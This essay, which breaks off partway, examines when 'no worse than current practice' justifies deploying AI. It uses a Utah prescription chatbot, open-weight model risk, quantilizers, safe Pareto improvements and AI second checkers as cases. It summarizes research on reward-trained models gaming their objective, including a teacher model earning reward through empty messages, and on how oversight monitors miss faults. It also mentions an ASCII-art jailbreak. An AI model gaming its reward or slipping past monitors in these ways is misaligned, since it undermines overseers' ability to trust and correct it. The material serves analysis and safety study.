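# When is "no worse than what people already do" a good argument for deploying AI?

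## What the argument says and what it assumes

A no-worse argument is the claim that a government, company or customer should allow a new system because its results will be no worse than what happens now. People make this argument when they propose giving AI an important job, such as deciding benefit claims, renewing prescriptions, driving cars, acting online on a user's behalf, or monitoring other AI systems. The reasoning is simple and often sound. Officials, doctors and drivers make mistakes every day, and most people would accept a machine that makes fewer.

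Anyone who argues this way has to pick a baseline, the state of affairs with which they compare the new system. Usually it is current human practice. They also have to pick something to count, and most often that is the error rate per act: the share of single decisions or actions that go wrong, whatever their number. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contains a very bare version of the comparison, for a tool that helps officials to score bids for contracts. When two humans reviewed the bids, inconsistency averaged 3.0%. When a human and the AI did it, the figure was 2.8%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points in the machine's favour satisfies the paper's "no-worse-than" criterion. (Inconsistency is not quite error, since two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.)

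### Three forms

The argument comes in a replacement form, an option form and a marginal form, and they fail in different ways.

In the replacement form of the argument, the system does a job people now do and makes no more errors per task. For example, in January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which a chatbot from the startup Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The chatbot questions the patient, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and then either renews it or passes the patient to a doctor. Critics objected that the database shows only which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, not laboratory results, blood pressure readings or doctors' notes, and they wanted Utah to require the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replied that emergency departments, telehealth companies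 and pharmacists often work without the full record too, so the rule would hold the chatbot to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records but not require them to.

The numbers offered in support of the argument are rates per act. State officials told Utah's medical licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. When the reviewer asked for more information, a second physician looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. The 97% figure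 is generous because adding a second reviewer can only raise the share of cases in which at least one approves. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

The option form of the argument is that a system only adds a choice, which anyone can decline. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made this argument about AI companions in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15 (passage reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). His default answer to whether AI friends would replace meeting people in person was "probably not", because physical connections are better in so many ways. The friendship figures, if right, show unmet demand, but the whole argument depends on his forecast of how people will behave once AI friends are available.

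The marginal form of the argument is that the harm would happen anyway, so this system adds little to it. OpenAI reasoned like this before it released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the most dangerous version they could by training the model further on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises. They then compared the result with existing models. It performed worse than OpenAI's own closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" capability level for biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other downloadable models, it might "marginally increase biological capabilities", but it did not advance the frontier of capabilities much. They write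 that these results contributed to the decision to release the model. They were trying to estimate marginal risk, the risk a system adds to a stated baseline, and several AI companies now have rules about it.

### What it gets right

The no-worse argument corrects a real mistake, which the economist Demsetz (1969) called the nirvana approach in *Information and Efficiency*. Demsetz complained that writers on public policy kept comparing existing arrangements with an ideal norm, finding a gap, and concluding that the existing arrangements were inefficient. The alternative was a "comparative institution approach", which compares real arrangements with each other and picks the one likely to fall least short of the ideal. In a passage quoted by the Conversable Economist (2021), Demsetz lists three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone: that the grass is greener elsewhere, that lunch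 is free, and that people could be different.

Much criticism of AI points out a system's errors and implicitly compares it with a human who makes none. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, answers the complaint that language models give different answers to the same question by noting that 100 security experts asked how to assess a system will also give massively different answers, as will one expert asked repeatedly over a few months. To the complaint that models make things up as they go along, Miessler replies that most people cannot say how they will finish a sentence they have begun. Inzlicht, in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, adds that bias is easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a hospital full of doctors. When researchers found that a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients,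 they could trace the bias to its use of past spending as a stand-in for need and largely remove it.

Still, people do apply standards to humans who hold serious jobs. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) did not oppose AI prescribing, but they wanted it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of testing and training before they can prescribe. Some defenders also ask for more than "no worse". Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, think public officials should ask case by case whether human or digital decision-making will work better, and should look for "demonstrable improvements over the status quo".

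The other side can also take the nirvana approach. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of doing so in an earlier and more famous article on property rights, which claimed to compare institutions but in Cole's view analysed only one. A proponent of AI does something similar by comparing the real performance of tired, biased humans with a machine's performance in a test. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the general pattern the "Awful Human Argument". They grant that human decisions are often awful, but object that this is no evidence that the machine is better, particularly in decisions about people, where an algorithm tends to favour whatever can be quantified and so changes what the decision is about.

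### Whether machine mistakes are different

Even an honest count of human and AI errors may mislead if the errors are of different kinds. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that societies already have safeguards against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they repeat a task for too long, and surgical teams count their instruments. These safeguards work because human mistakes are fairly predictable. They cluster at the edge of what someone knows, they get worse with fatigue, and the person often suspects that the task is beyond them. Language models, they wrote in January 2025, make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence, so a checker who looks where a human would err is looking in the wrong place.

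Models have improved enormously since then, and the authors conceded that some of the models' odd behavior resembles that of people. Small changes in the wording of an opinion poll can change people's answers too. But the point about safeguards still applies to better models, because it matters whether the existing checks catch the remaining errors, and a low error rate does not show whether they do.

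One reply to this line of criticism is that "AI is different" has become a way to dismiss any inconvenient precedent. The anonymous post *But AI is Different* makes this complaint about arguments that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. According to the post, whenever a sceptic cites history, the believer answers that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape the comparison, and no observation could ever prove the believer wrong. The post lists several tricks, including "disanalogy on demand", in which the system is described so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to some criticism of ordinary chatbots. However, as a comment under the post (signed by an AI agent) points out, someone who insists that AI is relevantly the same as what came before is also assuming something that needs to be shown.

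The solution is to name the specific ways the new system has to resemble the old one, instead of arguing about difference in general.

### The assumptions

There are seven of them.

1. The baseline is the right one. It should be what would really happen without the system, which may be better than the worst current practice and worse than the official procedure. It also has to stay put, or each new system becomes the excuse for the next.
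2. The harms are of the same kinds. A new channel is a way of causing or suffering harm that did not exist under the baseline, and a count of familiar errors will miss it. Schneier and Sanders mention people who got chatbots to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols, a trick no human would fall for.
3. The volume stays the same. A lower error rate per act means fewer errors only if the number of acts does not grow faster than the rate falls.
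4. There is time to correct. Correction capacity is the number of errors that appeals, reviewers or repair teams can put right in a given time, and most institutions have only as much of it as human decision-makers made necessary.
5. Errors are independent. A hundred clerks will mostly make different mistakes, whereas a hundred copies of one model may all make the same one on the same morning (correlated errors, which share a cause).
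6. Everyone else behaves as before. Supervisors may check less once they know a machine is checking, and applicants may start to write for the machine.
7. There is a way back. If the results are bad, somebody will notice, has the power to stop, and can return to the old arrangement, which means that people who know how to do the job must still be around.

The replacement form needs all seven assumptions. High-frequency trading shows how several can fail at once. Schneier and Sanders observe in *Where AI Provides Value* that computers that traded faster ended up doing a different kind of trading, with its own strategies and risks. The option form depends above all on everyone else behaving as before. I may decline an AI friend, but if my human friends accept theirs and stop calling, I have lost something that my right to decline cannot restore. The weak point of the marginal form is the baseline,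 because each release in a long series can add little to the one before, yet together they can add a great deal. A way back is also a problem for this form, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) defends automated oversight on the grounds that human operators get tired and miss things, so even an imperfect AI auditor can add a margin of safety. The paper also calls for measurements of how people respond to the auditor and how often human and machine fail together. If operators become less careful because the auditor is there, it partly replaces their checking instead of adding to it.

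On paper, Utah does better than most against the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its memorandum that the comparison with emergency departments and pharmacists was "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, a local pharmacist may remember them, and missing records matter most in chronic illness, which the pilot serves. But the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and the baseline includes people who get no renewal at all. One estimate in the memorandum is that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

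The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement rates can easily miss this harm, because a correct renewal can still be a missed chance to reassess treatment. The board asked for an immediate suspension of the pilot. State officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mostly on the grounds that errors could be corrected and the pilot reversed. A physician reviews every renewal in the first phase, later phases begin only if the earlier ones prove safe, and the state can cancel the pilot at any time.

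I expect the present evidence to stop applying as the volume of cases grows. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told the Associated Press of a future in which doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. Reviewing every case, as happens now, will not be possible at that volume, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample in the second phase.

### The clerks and the appeals office

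A falling error rate can mislead. Suppose clerks in a public office make 10,000 decisions a year and get 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. An appeals office can rehear 1,000 cases a year, so if everyone with a wrong decision appeals and nobody else does, it corrects every error. An AI system then replaces the clerks. It gets only 2% of decisions wrong, but because it is cheap and fast, the office uses it to make 200,000 decisions a year, which results in 4,000 errors.

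| | Clerks | System, same caseload | System, larger caseload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Error rate per act | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Appeals office can rehear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors left standing | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |

With the caseload unchanged, the no-worse argument is correct. With the larger caseload, the error rate has fallen by more than half, but 3,000 people a year are left with a wrong decision, up from none. The rate after appeals is also worse, because the share of decisions that stay wrong has risen from zero to 1.5%.

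If the system makes N decisions with error rate e, and the appeals office can fix C errors, then N × e − C errors remain, or zero if that is negative. At a 2% error rate, this office can fix all the errors in up to 50,000 decisions. At 200,000 decisions, the system would need an error rate of 0.5% or lower for appeals to fix every error. The assumption that only wronged people appeal also favors the system. If one unfounded appeal arrives for every justified one, the office can still hear all the appeals against the clerks' decisions, which take exactly 1,000 hearings. The system's decisions produce 8,000 appeals, and if the office hears 1,000 of them in the order they arrive, it fixes about 500 errors and leaves 3,500.

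None of this settles whether the office should use the system, because the table does not show what would have happened to the other 190,000 people without it. They might have been waiting in a queue. Inzlicht gives the example of Canada, where more than 260,000 people sought asylum in 2023 and the government takes about four years to decide a claim. For people in that position, a fast decision that is right 98% of the time could be a large gain, even with poor prospects on appeal. But if the system instead searches old files for people who may owe the state money, and no clerk would ever have looked at the 190,000, the figures in the table stay the same while most of the 3,000 are people given a false debt who would otherwise have been left alone.

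## Proofs that a new system cannot do worse

In some settings, economists, statisticians and AI researchers have proved that certain additions to existing practice cannot leave anyone worse off, or can do so only up to a known limit. People mainly dispute whether a real deployment meets the conditions of these proofs, not whether the proofs are correct.

### One person with a new option

If a person picks the best of several options, adding another cannot leave them with a worse choice, because they can still pick any of the old ones. This is the simplest version of the option form of the argument. It requires that the old options stay available on the same terms, that the person can tell which option is best, and that the rest of the world does not react. The last condition is needed because in games with several players, an extra option can harm even the player who receives it.

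The statistician I. J. Good gave a similar proof for free information in 1967, showing that a rational person never expects to lose by looking at it before choosing. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the proof with a race between horses A and B, which are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 otherwise, so each bet loses $0.50 on average and it is better not to bet. But A has a 3/4 chance of winning if it rains, and B has a 3/4 chance if the sun shines. Someone who hears an accurate forecast can bet on the horse that is more likely to win and expect to gain $0.25.

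The general proof takes a few lines. Whatever the news turns out to be, the person can still do what they would have done without it. Someone who always ignores the news gets, on average, exactly what they would have got before. Someone who picks the best option after each possible piece of news does at least as well as that. If p(E) is the probability of learning E, and f ranges over the options, then

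Σ p(E) × max over f of (expected value of f given E) ≥ max over f of (expected value of f).

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information. If someone could reproduce one source by adding random noise to another, everyone who maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the original, whatever decision they face. Conversely, if one source is at least as good as a second for every such person in every decision, someone could reproduce the second by adding random noise to the first. By this reasoning, a doctor who sees a patient's chart and an AI's opinion should do no worse on average than a doctor who sees only the chart.

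But the doctor has to give the opinion the right weight. Neth points out that Good's proof assumes people are certain they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability, a certainty nobody has good grounds for. Suppose a charming stranger at the racetrack offers a bettor a worthless tip. If the bettor has a 20% chance of falling for it, and falling for it costs $0.50, then listening costs $0.10 on average and gains nothing, so it is rational to walk away.

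Other departures from the ideal have the same effect. According to *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023), people who change their minds too little in response to evidence may strictly prefer less of it, and Blackwell's result also fails in some models of confirmation bias. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to people whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite an experiment in *Value of Partial Information* (2025) in which information had a negative value for most of the subjects who disliked unknown odds.

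For AI, the most important gap in the argument may be one that Good noticed in 1974 and Neth mentions in a footnote. The argument does not work when one person decides whether someone else should have the information. Most deployments are like that, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool for its doctors or a benefits agency buys an AI tool for its clerks. Even if the tool is accurate, the hospital cannot assume that its doctors will trust it exactly as much as they should.

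### Quantilizers

The replacement form needs a different proof, because the machine acts instead of the person. Jessica Taylor supplied one while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. Taylor was worried about systems that pursue a score too hard. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, appeared at a 2016 workshop.

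A quantilizer starts from a list of everything a human might do in the situation, with the probability of each action. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, with the same relative probabilities as the human. With q = 100%, it imitates the human. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action a human might take.

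The limit on harm follows from the rescaling. Under the human, the kept actions have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let D(a) be the probability that the human takes action a, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(a) the harm the action causes, which may be zero but not negative. Then

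expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × the human's expected harm.

The idea is attractive mainly because nobody has to know what the harm is or write it down. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

This guarantee is weaker than "no worse", and the difference can be large. Suppose that one human action in a million ends in disaster. A quantilizer with q = 1% may multiply that risk by up to 100, to one in 10,000, with the worst case occurring when every disastrous action ranks in the top 1%. If disasters had nothing to do with the score, the risk would stay at one in a million. But it would be unwise to count on that, because a trading plan that crashes the market may be very profitable.

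Volume then multiplies the risk again. Say that the human does 100 such acts a day and the system does 10,000.

| | Acts a day | Risk per act | Expected disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 27 years |
| System that imitates the human (q = 100%) | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | One in 100 days |
| Quantilizer with q = 1%, worst case | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | One a day |

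The last row is consistent with the theorem. Changing q cannot solve the problem either, because even the most cautious setting, q = 100%, only returns the system to the human's error rate per act, while the system still acts a hundred times as often.

The table is also based on the assumption that each action's harm can be counted separately and added up. But some harm comes from combinations of actions, such as a series of sales that are each harmless but together drain a market. Suppose damage occurs only when two actions in a row both come from the top 1%. A human does this once in 10,000 pairs, whereas a quantilizer that picks each action separately from that 1% does it every time. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Ranking whole plans for the day instead of single actions restores the limit of 1/q, but it gives the system much less room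 to improve on the human at each step.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the guarantee depends on which effects the score leaves out. The guarantee holds if the omitted effects are only harms and humans rarely cause them. If the omitted effects may be hugely good as well as hugely bad, only plain imitation comes with a guarantee. For example, a surgeon's unrecorded rescues may balance the unrecorded deaths they cause, but a system that copies only the top-scoring 1% of the surgeon's decisions may repeat the ones that cause deaths and leave out the ones that save people.

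Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned its score by leaning forward. A system trained to maximize the score leaned until it fell over. On all three tasks the quantilizers did better than the maximizer by the true measure. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied. The quantilizers in these tests were small networks trained on a limited number of human games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

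### When the human is only an imitation

Nobody knows the exact probability of everything a human might do, so developers instead use a model that has learned to predict human behavior from examples. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this substitution can lose the safety that the human was meant to provide.

Their target is a common way of building chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn a reward, such as high ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the new system's text gives, on average, that it came from the new system and not the original. If the new system sometimes takes an action to which the original gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.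 If the original were a perfect copy of a trustworthy human, a finite limit on the divergence would therefore rule out everything that the human would never do.

A learned imitation hardly ever assigns an action zero probability, because a finite set of examples cannot rule out everything the human would refuse to do. Suppose a human would never wire a client's money to a stranger, but the imitation assigns this a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 1% that relies on the imitation may do it as often as once in 10,000 times. That is within 100 times the imitation's risk, but the human's risk was zero.

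The paper's main theorem is about an ideal imitator that gives weight to every hypothesis about the human that a computer program could express, with more weight on shorter programs.

1. Take any hypothesis that fits what the human has done so far.
2. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the human will do whatever earns close to the maximum reward.
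3. The data cannot tell the two apart, because the event has not happened yet.
4. The variant needs a slightly longer program. If it is Δ bits longer, it gets at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. For Δ = 20, that is about one part in a million.
5. A system that is training for reward can therefore wait for the event and then follow the variant. It pays a penalty of about Δ bits once, and almost nothing afterwards.

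The size of the penalty depends on how simple the goal and the event are to describe, and hardly at all on how well the humans behaved. More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have happened, which leaves fewer simple events that are still new. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it to the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

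To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers had the language model Mixtral play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, and limited its total divergence from the original model over the conversation. The teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies back. Each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5, which was apparently better than risking a negative one. The teacher did this some of the time under the tighter limit (10 units) and much more often under the looser one (20 units). A limit of 10 units allows behavior that the original model would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". When another model,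 GPT-3.5, compared the transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the tightly limited one in 85% of cases.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, as its authors admit. Silence was a simple behavior that the imitation had failed to rule out, and training found and exploited it. But the theorem also implies that behavior close to the maximum reward will be simple, which the experiment did not test, and the ideal imitator in the proof is nothing like a real language model. Both the teacher and its judge are also far weaker than the models of 2026. The experiment is best read as an example of the mechanism, and it gives no estimate of how often deployed systems fail this way.

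Cohen and colleagues also propose a remedy, a cautious imitator that keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a human for help. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the cautious imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does, so limiting a system's distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the human. The requests for help become rarer over time. However, Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator when they published the proposal.

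In the replacement form of the argument, "it learned from our best people" is therefore good evidence about how a system will handle familiar cases, but much weaker evidence about new ones. Utah's prescription chatbot is less exposed to this problem than most systems because it can hand any patient over to a doctor, but somebody still has to make sure it does so in unfamiliar cases.

### Delegates who bargain

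The proof is harder when several parties each send an AI to bargain for them, because they may have no idea how the bargaining would go by default and so have no baseline. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) found a way to do without one in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The paper calls such a change safe if this holds however the delegates would have played the original game.

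In the paper's example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an empty desert with oil under it. Each appoints a delegate, who chooses whether to have an army and whether to demand the desert. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, with a payoff of 5 for the invader and −5 for the victim, so each side is always better off with an army, and both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each.

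The safe improvement is for the countries to jointly instruct their delegates to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it still meant a war and a loss of 3. The delegates now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should play it in the same way. The real results are different, because when neither side has brought an army, two leaders who both demand a desert only split the gains.

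| What the delegates choose | Real payoffs with armies (default) | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every row, the new instructions are at least as good for both countries, and in the first they are much better. Showing this doesn't require an estimate of the chance of war. If each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, war breaks out in one game in 16 on average, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the delegates would never have gone to war, the instructions change nothing.

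The proof assumes that the delegates never choose an option when another would be better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Both assumptions seem reasonable for competent delegates. The assumptions about the countries are more demanding. Their instructions must be public and binding, and each country's instruction must depend on the other's, because a country that disarms alone invites an invasion.

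Secret instructions would also ruin the arrangement. Suppose Aliceland privately tells its delegate that a clash without armies is harmless, which is true. That delegate will then always demand the desert. If Bobbesia's delegate realizes this but still treats a clash as a war, it will always give in, and Bobbesia will get 0, less than its average of 0.75 in the old equilibrium.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, is enthusiastic about safe Pareto improvements but has several worries about them. Once conflict is less harmful, each party has a reason to make larger demands, much as insured people may take more risks. A party could refuse to join and bargain harder against those who do. The parties may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. A party could address the first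 worry by joining only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made otherwise, but someone would then have to verify what an AI would have demanded in a situation that never happened.

Later work has changed what the parties need to commit to. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses renegotiation, in which programs bargain as before and move to a better outcome if the first result is wasteful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also let the parties pay each other. In tests of several methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the parties now had money to divide.

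Even a perfect safe Pareto improvement protects only the players. For example, if two shops are in a price war, delegates who ended it could leave both shops better off in every case while their customers paid higher prices.

A mediator is another way to make delegation attractive. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a program that lets players hand over their chosen move instead of making it themselves. In two-player games, handing over a move is never worse for a player if the other player's choice stays the same, but the other player may choose differently once the mediator exists. The paper compares stable outcomes with and without the mediator by total payoff, so one player could still end up worse off.

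### A second checker

Adding an AI as a second checker looks like the safest change, because the human keeps doing the job and the AI only flags possible faults. If a human inspector misses 10% of faults, the AI misses 20%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 10% × 20% = 2% of cases. Adding the AI then removes four fifths of the errors, even though it misses twice as many faults as the human.

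This is the core of Nelu Radpour's case for imperfect AI audit layers in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. Radpour was replying to a paper that tested AI models on laboratory safety and judged them unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. A 70% model would be alarming as a replacement for a safety officer, but adding it to a researcher who spots 80% of hazards would cut the share missed from 20% to 6%. For a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only half, the share would fall from 50% to 15%. Radpour expects the AI to miss different hazards than the researcher because a language model does not tire, get tunnel vision in an emergency, or grow used to bad practices over months of routine work.

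Those figures come from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent and the human stays as careful as before. Radpour acknowledges that both conditions can fail. If the inspector relaxes and misses 50% of faults, 50% × 20% = 10% of faults get through, the same as without the AI. Correlated misses also let more faults through, and the two effects can combine.

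| Human misses | AI misses, out of the faults the human misses | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No AI | 10% |
| 10% | 20% (independent) | 2% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% (independent) | 10% |
| 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |

In every row with an AI, its overall miss rate is still 20%. The second-to-last row is the most worrying in practice, because two modest changes together eliminate the benefit. The human has become somewhat less careful, and the AI tends to miss the same faults as the human.

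Some correlation between the human's misses and the AI's is almost inevitable, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose that one fault in ten is well hidden. The human misses 55% of the hidden faults and 5% of the others, or 10% overall. The AI misses 65% and 15%, or 20% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both miss 4.25% of faults, more than double the 2% given by multiplying the overall miss rates.

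In two cases, a second checker provably cannot increase the number of missed faults, as long as people act on its alarms. The first is when the human stays as careful as before. Every fault that gets through is then one the human would have missed anyway, so correlated misses can at most cancel the benefit. The second is when the AI alone misses no more faults than the human used to. Even if the human then stopped looking altogether, the result would be no worse. Missed faults can increase when the AI is weaker than the human and the human relaxes, as in the bottom row of the table, where the inspector finds only what the AI has already flagged. This could happen with Radpour's laboratory assistant, which spots 70% of hazards, while the rested researcher spots 80%.

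False alarms make it harder to keep people acting on the warnings. Radpour regards them as mere friction compared with a missed hazard, which is fair when a miss may mean an explosion. But suppose that 10 out of 1,000 procedures are dangerous and that the AI wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, which makes about 50 false alarms. The human would have overlooked one of the 10 dangerous procedures, and if the AI's misses are independent of the human's, the AI has an 80% chance of catching it. The laboratory therefore gets roughly 60 false alarms for each danger that the AI catches and the human would have missed. The benefit depends on people still taking the alarms seriously after the first few dozen.

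## Models in which a new option or incentive leaves people worse off

The proof that an extra option cannot hurt no longer applies once people respond to each other. Economists and mathematicians have built many models in which everyone chooses sensibly and anyone may refuse the new option, yet the outcome is worse than before.

### A free road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the best-known case in a 1968 paper, translated into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005). A version with rounder numbers is easier to follow.

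Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End every morning, through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and the number of minutes it takes is the number of drivers on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes whatever the traffic. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, because if one were faster, some would switch to it. With 2,000 drivers on each, everyone takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

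The city now opens a free one-way link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads, which takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. Others follow, and when all 4,000 drivers use the link, each narrow road takes 40 minutes and the whole trip takes 80. A driver who switched back alone to the old route through A would take even longer, 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, according to HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from a geometry lab at Heidelberg University.

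Every driver can still ignore the link and take an old route, but once others use the link, the old routes take longer than the original 65 minutes. The table shows what happens as more drivers take the link, assuming the rest split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Minutes with the link | Minutes on an old route | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 (for the first to try it) | 65 | 65 |
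| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for anyone who goes back) | 80 |

In every row, drivers who use the link are faster than drivers who don't. A city that compared the two groups would therefore find a benefit at every stage, including the last, when everybody has lost 15 minutes. A company could easily make the same mistake with AI by comparing employees who use a new tool with colleagues who don't. If the users' output slows their colleagues' work, part of the measured benefit is harm to the comparison group.

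The paradox also depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers, the link cuts the trip from 55 minutes to 40. It lengthens the trip only when there are between 3,000 and 9,000 drivers, and above 9,000 nobody uses it. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, report the same pattern for Braess's original example, in which the trip takes 83 minutes without the extra road and 92 with it when there are six units of traffic. In that example, the road lengthens the trip only between 2.58 and 8.89 units. An accurate trial in light traffic could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about heavy traffic.

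The paradox also depends on drivers choosing their own routes. Nagurney and Nagurney explain that it cannot occur if a central controller assigns routes to minimize total travel time. Tolls can achieve the same result while still letting drivers choose. In Braess's example, a toll worth 30 minutes on each narrow road and 3 minutes on each wide one is enough to keep everyone off the link.

A proof like this shows that a free option can hurt everyone and lists conditions that can be checked, but it doesn't show how many real roads meet them. Steinberg and Zangwill concluded in 1983 that the paradox is about as likely to occur as not when a city adds a road, but they assumed that travel times rise linearly with traffic. The evidence from real streets is at best suggestive. Traffic improved when New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and Stuttgart eased its congestion by closing a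 street it had just built. These were not controlled experiments, and many of the reports come from newspapers, which have little reason to cover a closure that caused the expected jam. Laboratory tests give more control, and Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) used language models as the drivers in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*.

### News that destroys insurance

Good proved that free information cannot hurt a rational person who decides alone, but public information can, because everyone else learns it too and may change the terms they offer. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) compares the value of advance knowledge to one person with its value to a whole community, and the two can differ greatly. Economists now call it the "Hirshleifer effect" when public news destroys the chance to insure.

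Suppose 100 households each own a house worth $100,000, and exactly one of the houses will burn down this year, but nobody knows which. If an insurer has no costs of its own, it can charge each household $1,000 and pay $100,000 to the one that has the fire. Suppose instead that a free and perfectly accurate forecast identifies the house before anyone buys a policy. No insurer will cover that house for less than $100,000, and the other 99 households no longer want insurance.

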